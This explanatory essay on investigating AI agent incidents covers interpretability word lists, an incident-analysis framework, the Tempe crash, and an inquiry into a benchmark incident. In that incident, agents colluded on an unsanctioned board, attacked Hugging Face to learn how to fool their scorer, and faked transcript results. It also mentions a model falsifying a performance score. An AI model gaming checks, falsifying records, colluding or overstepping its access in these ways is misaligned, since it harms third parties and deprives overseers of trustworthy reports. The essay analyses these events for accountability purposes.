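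Neel Nanda, an outside researcher at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with published weights. But a list of active words falls far short of an explanation. It can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and it captures concepts poorly when they have no single-word name. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and others need interpretation. For example, "realistic" became active while Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score. Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an intention to make the figures look plausible, but the word alone could equally fit a judgement that they already looked plausible.

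Some behaviour does not depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one while a model was working on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An agent's well-practised habits might likewise not show up in the list of words.

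For the flight booking, the list might include the airline's name, "email" and "favourite". The owner still couldn't tell whether her praise had determined the choice or the agent had noticed it but chosen on price. She probably couldn't obtain the list either, since reading it requires access to the model's internal activity. But the list can suggest a reason to test. The agent's developer could delete the email and rerun the booking several times to see whether the praise had made a difference.

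## Investigations of agents in real use

People who investigate a serious incident usually have less control than a developer who can rerun a travel agent's booking. Many agents may have interacted for days, and the investigators have to work from whatever records remain. Readers can still judge the investigators' explanation by whether it is true and whether it helps them predict what similar agents will do.

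*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of such incidents into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices in training and design, which stay the same wherever the agent works. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

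In one example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. The order system limits how often the agent can consult it, so some customers get generic advice instead. A developer who tested the agent on a quiet day would probably find nothing wrong.

To find out which factors mattered, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain these, because reporting is voluntary and a chain of thought or browsing history can be sensitive. Even a developer with full access may not find the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused it.

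### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in 2019 that the software had detected the woman several seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

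The human operator, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road.

The software's errors explain why the car did not brake in time, and the operator's distraction explains why she did not either. Uber's practices explain why so much depended on one person whom hardly anyone was checking. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. If it had stopped there, Uber could have replaced her and kept the same software and supervision.

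The three groups that Ezell and colleagues propose can include the software's errors, but none is specifically for how a company supervises its staff. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme they cite, has one level for unsafe supervision and another for organisational influences.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

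Two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to find out why. The resulting report is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, the last of them at OpenAI's request:

- Which models took part?
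- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not have read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to several million tokens (word fragments averaging about three quarters of a word), and reading a million tokens at 250 words a minute takes about 50 hours.

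A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore did most of the reading. It went through all the transcripts 12 times, looking each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the most relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. In further runs, the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis free of charge, and the investigators took no payment.

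### What the agents were after

Theft does not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face instead of submitting the answers they already had, although it first seemed to be the motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the full report that they had needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task in the benchmark.

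Wijk and colleagues found the missing belief in the agents' chains of thought. The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. From it they concluded that the scorer, the program that marks their answers, would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They therefore hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

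The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check transcripts in this way. They could have passed just by submitting their flags. The reason explanation is still true, and an investigator who knew only how the scorer actually worked would have found the attack baffling.

GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. Most had more than one motive.

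| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The early account was therefore incomplete but had some basis. The two motives overlap, since a record of somebody else's attempt might show how the scorer had judged it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

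In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the agents often acknowledged that what they or others were doing was unintended, so they had not misunderstood their task. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among all the transcripts, the model found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

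All this evidence comes from chains of thought, which can omit what influenced a model, but some of the agents' actions support it. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments on the scorer and send the results to the board. An agent that cared only about its own flag would have had little reason to do that.

A stricter test would be to tell similar agents that nobody will read their transcripts. If the supposed check drove their behaviour, most should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

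### What training might explain

The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues therefore describe what the agents wanted and believed, but not how they came to have those aims or what internal process turned their aims and beliefs into action. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the research model.

One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the board almost as instructions. Training might also have rewarded agents for passing tests by any means available. Both explanations fit the same transcripts, but a developer who accepted the first might teach agents to check who is giving them instructions, while one who accepted the second would change what training rewards.

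Wijk and colleagues report that, according to ExploitGym's developers, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent given one of these programs had no honest way to pass, so it looked for other ways. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had enough computing budget to run for days.

These facts support the view that the benchmark contributed, and repairing or removing the impossible tasks would be a sensible precaution. It is less clear how much this would help, because some agents using the board had solvable tasks, and Wijk and colleagues do not report how often each group joined the attack. Comparing the two rates would help, although agents with solvable tasks could still have followed the others.

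### How separate agents came to work together

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder of the board shared its own notes with it. This second agent began dividing up the work of fooling the scorer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to risk their own tasks in experiments.

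The coordinator of the earlier work contributed some assignments to the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led it. Early on 11 July, one of them found an opening and another confirmed it on the board. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

The agents' readiness to answer one another's requests seems more important than who spoke first. The main board would not have existed without the founder's first message, but a different board, unknown to the founder, had already been running for five hours. If the founder had never asked for help, the agents might well have gathered there instead. Removing any one of the 700 attackers would probably have changed little either, as in the letter game.

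The history of the board's mailboxes shows how investigators can trace a group habit. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without having seen the first, and its version caught on. About eight hours after that, another agent opened a mailbox, and a different agent looked at it and wrote that it would follow the new convention. Wijk and colleagues could distinguish copying from reinvention because the transcripts record what agents read as well as what they wrote. The messages alone would have shown only that mailboxes became common.

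The end of the attack is harder to explain. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main organisers. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the following day. The drop in activity does not show that the agents had lost interest or had second thoughts.

### Records altered by the agents

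The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked results. In one, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, but the investigators had to rely on the same transcripts.

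The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case, that of the board's founder. All the fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. They reason that if any agents had progressed to large, well-hidden fakes, there should also have been some moderately skilled ones. This argument is fair, but it depends on a search that missed an obvious case.

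The share of agents that *wanted* to tamper with their transcripts depends on the definition. A narrow search found clear interest in at least 20 per cent of them. Looser searches, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave about 50 per cent. The model found no agents planning to falsify their chains of thought, so the known tampering affects the evidence about what the agents did more than the evidence about why they did it.

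Missing records could matter as much as false ones. To estimate how much they lacked, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had the model search the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. It found that moment for 93 messages and identified a likely author for six more. They conclude that they had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With only 100 messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share traced to an exact moment runs from about 86 to 97 per cent.

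This was a great improvement on the first two visits, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts. A check by OpenAI suggested that those covered only around 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. The investigators discovered the successful fakes only on the third visit. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, which would have left them with a much less complete account and unaware that some of their evidence was false.

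### An analyst from the same family

GPT-5.6 Sol was a problematic choice of analyst because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues found that its analyses often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another run of the model generated a response saying that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

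The model also made plainer mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some only after a while, and expect that others remain. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board is fairly reliable because a simple program can count them. The table of motives is less reliable because it depends on how the model interpreted long and cryptic passages. If the model was too charitable, it may have described some agents as curious about the scorer when they mainly wanted to steal solutions. A language model from another developer could classify the same 100 transcripts, and people could read the passages on which the two models disagreed. Agreement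 would make a shared bias towards the agents less likely, though it would not prove that both models were right.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove any information from the report that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained over 100 direct quotations from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they had to paraphrase others. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

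Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms was too narrow and could not be called independent. The agreed scope excluded the unsanctioned boards that agents had been using in training since May and the additional OpenAI systems they compromised after 13 July. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the last point. They write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. After they reported that their transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

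The critics are right that the inquiry was not independent in the way the Tempe investigation was. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel a company to hand over evidence, and it decides itself what to publish. A restricted inquiry was still better than none. It corrected the public account of the motive and revealed that agents had falsified records, which OpenAI and others will need to know when they investigate the next incident.

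METR had set out what a fuller inquiry would require shortly before this one began. As The Decoder reports, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions. Investigators should ask which training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The Hugging Face inquiry met only some of METR's conditions:

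| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering most of the activity in one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
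| Ideally, remove parts of the training data and see how behaviour changes | Not possible without access to training |
| Allow weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

Removing training data would be the most direct test of the two suggestions about training. If agents trained without the collaborative tasks ignored the board, those tasks would be a likely cause. But retraining a large model several times would be expensive, and only the developer could do it. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can come first, so the public learns the basic facts sooner.

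METR also proposes asking which safeguards were active. The agreed questions for the Hugging Face inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which excluded most of the kind of company-level analysis that the Tempe report included alongside its findings on the car and its operator. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Wijk and colleagues explain in detail why an agent would join the attack, but their terms did not let them investigate why nobody at OpenAI stopped it.
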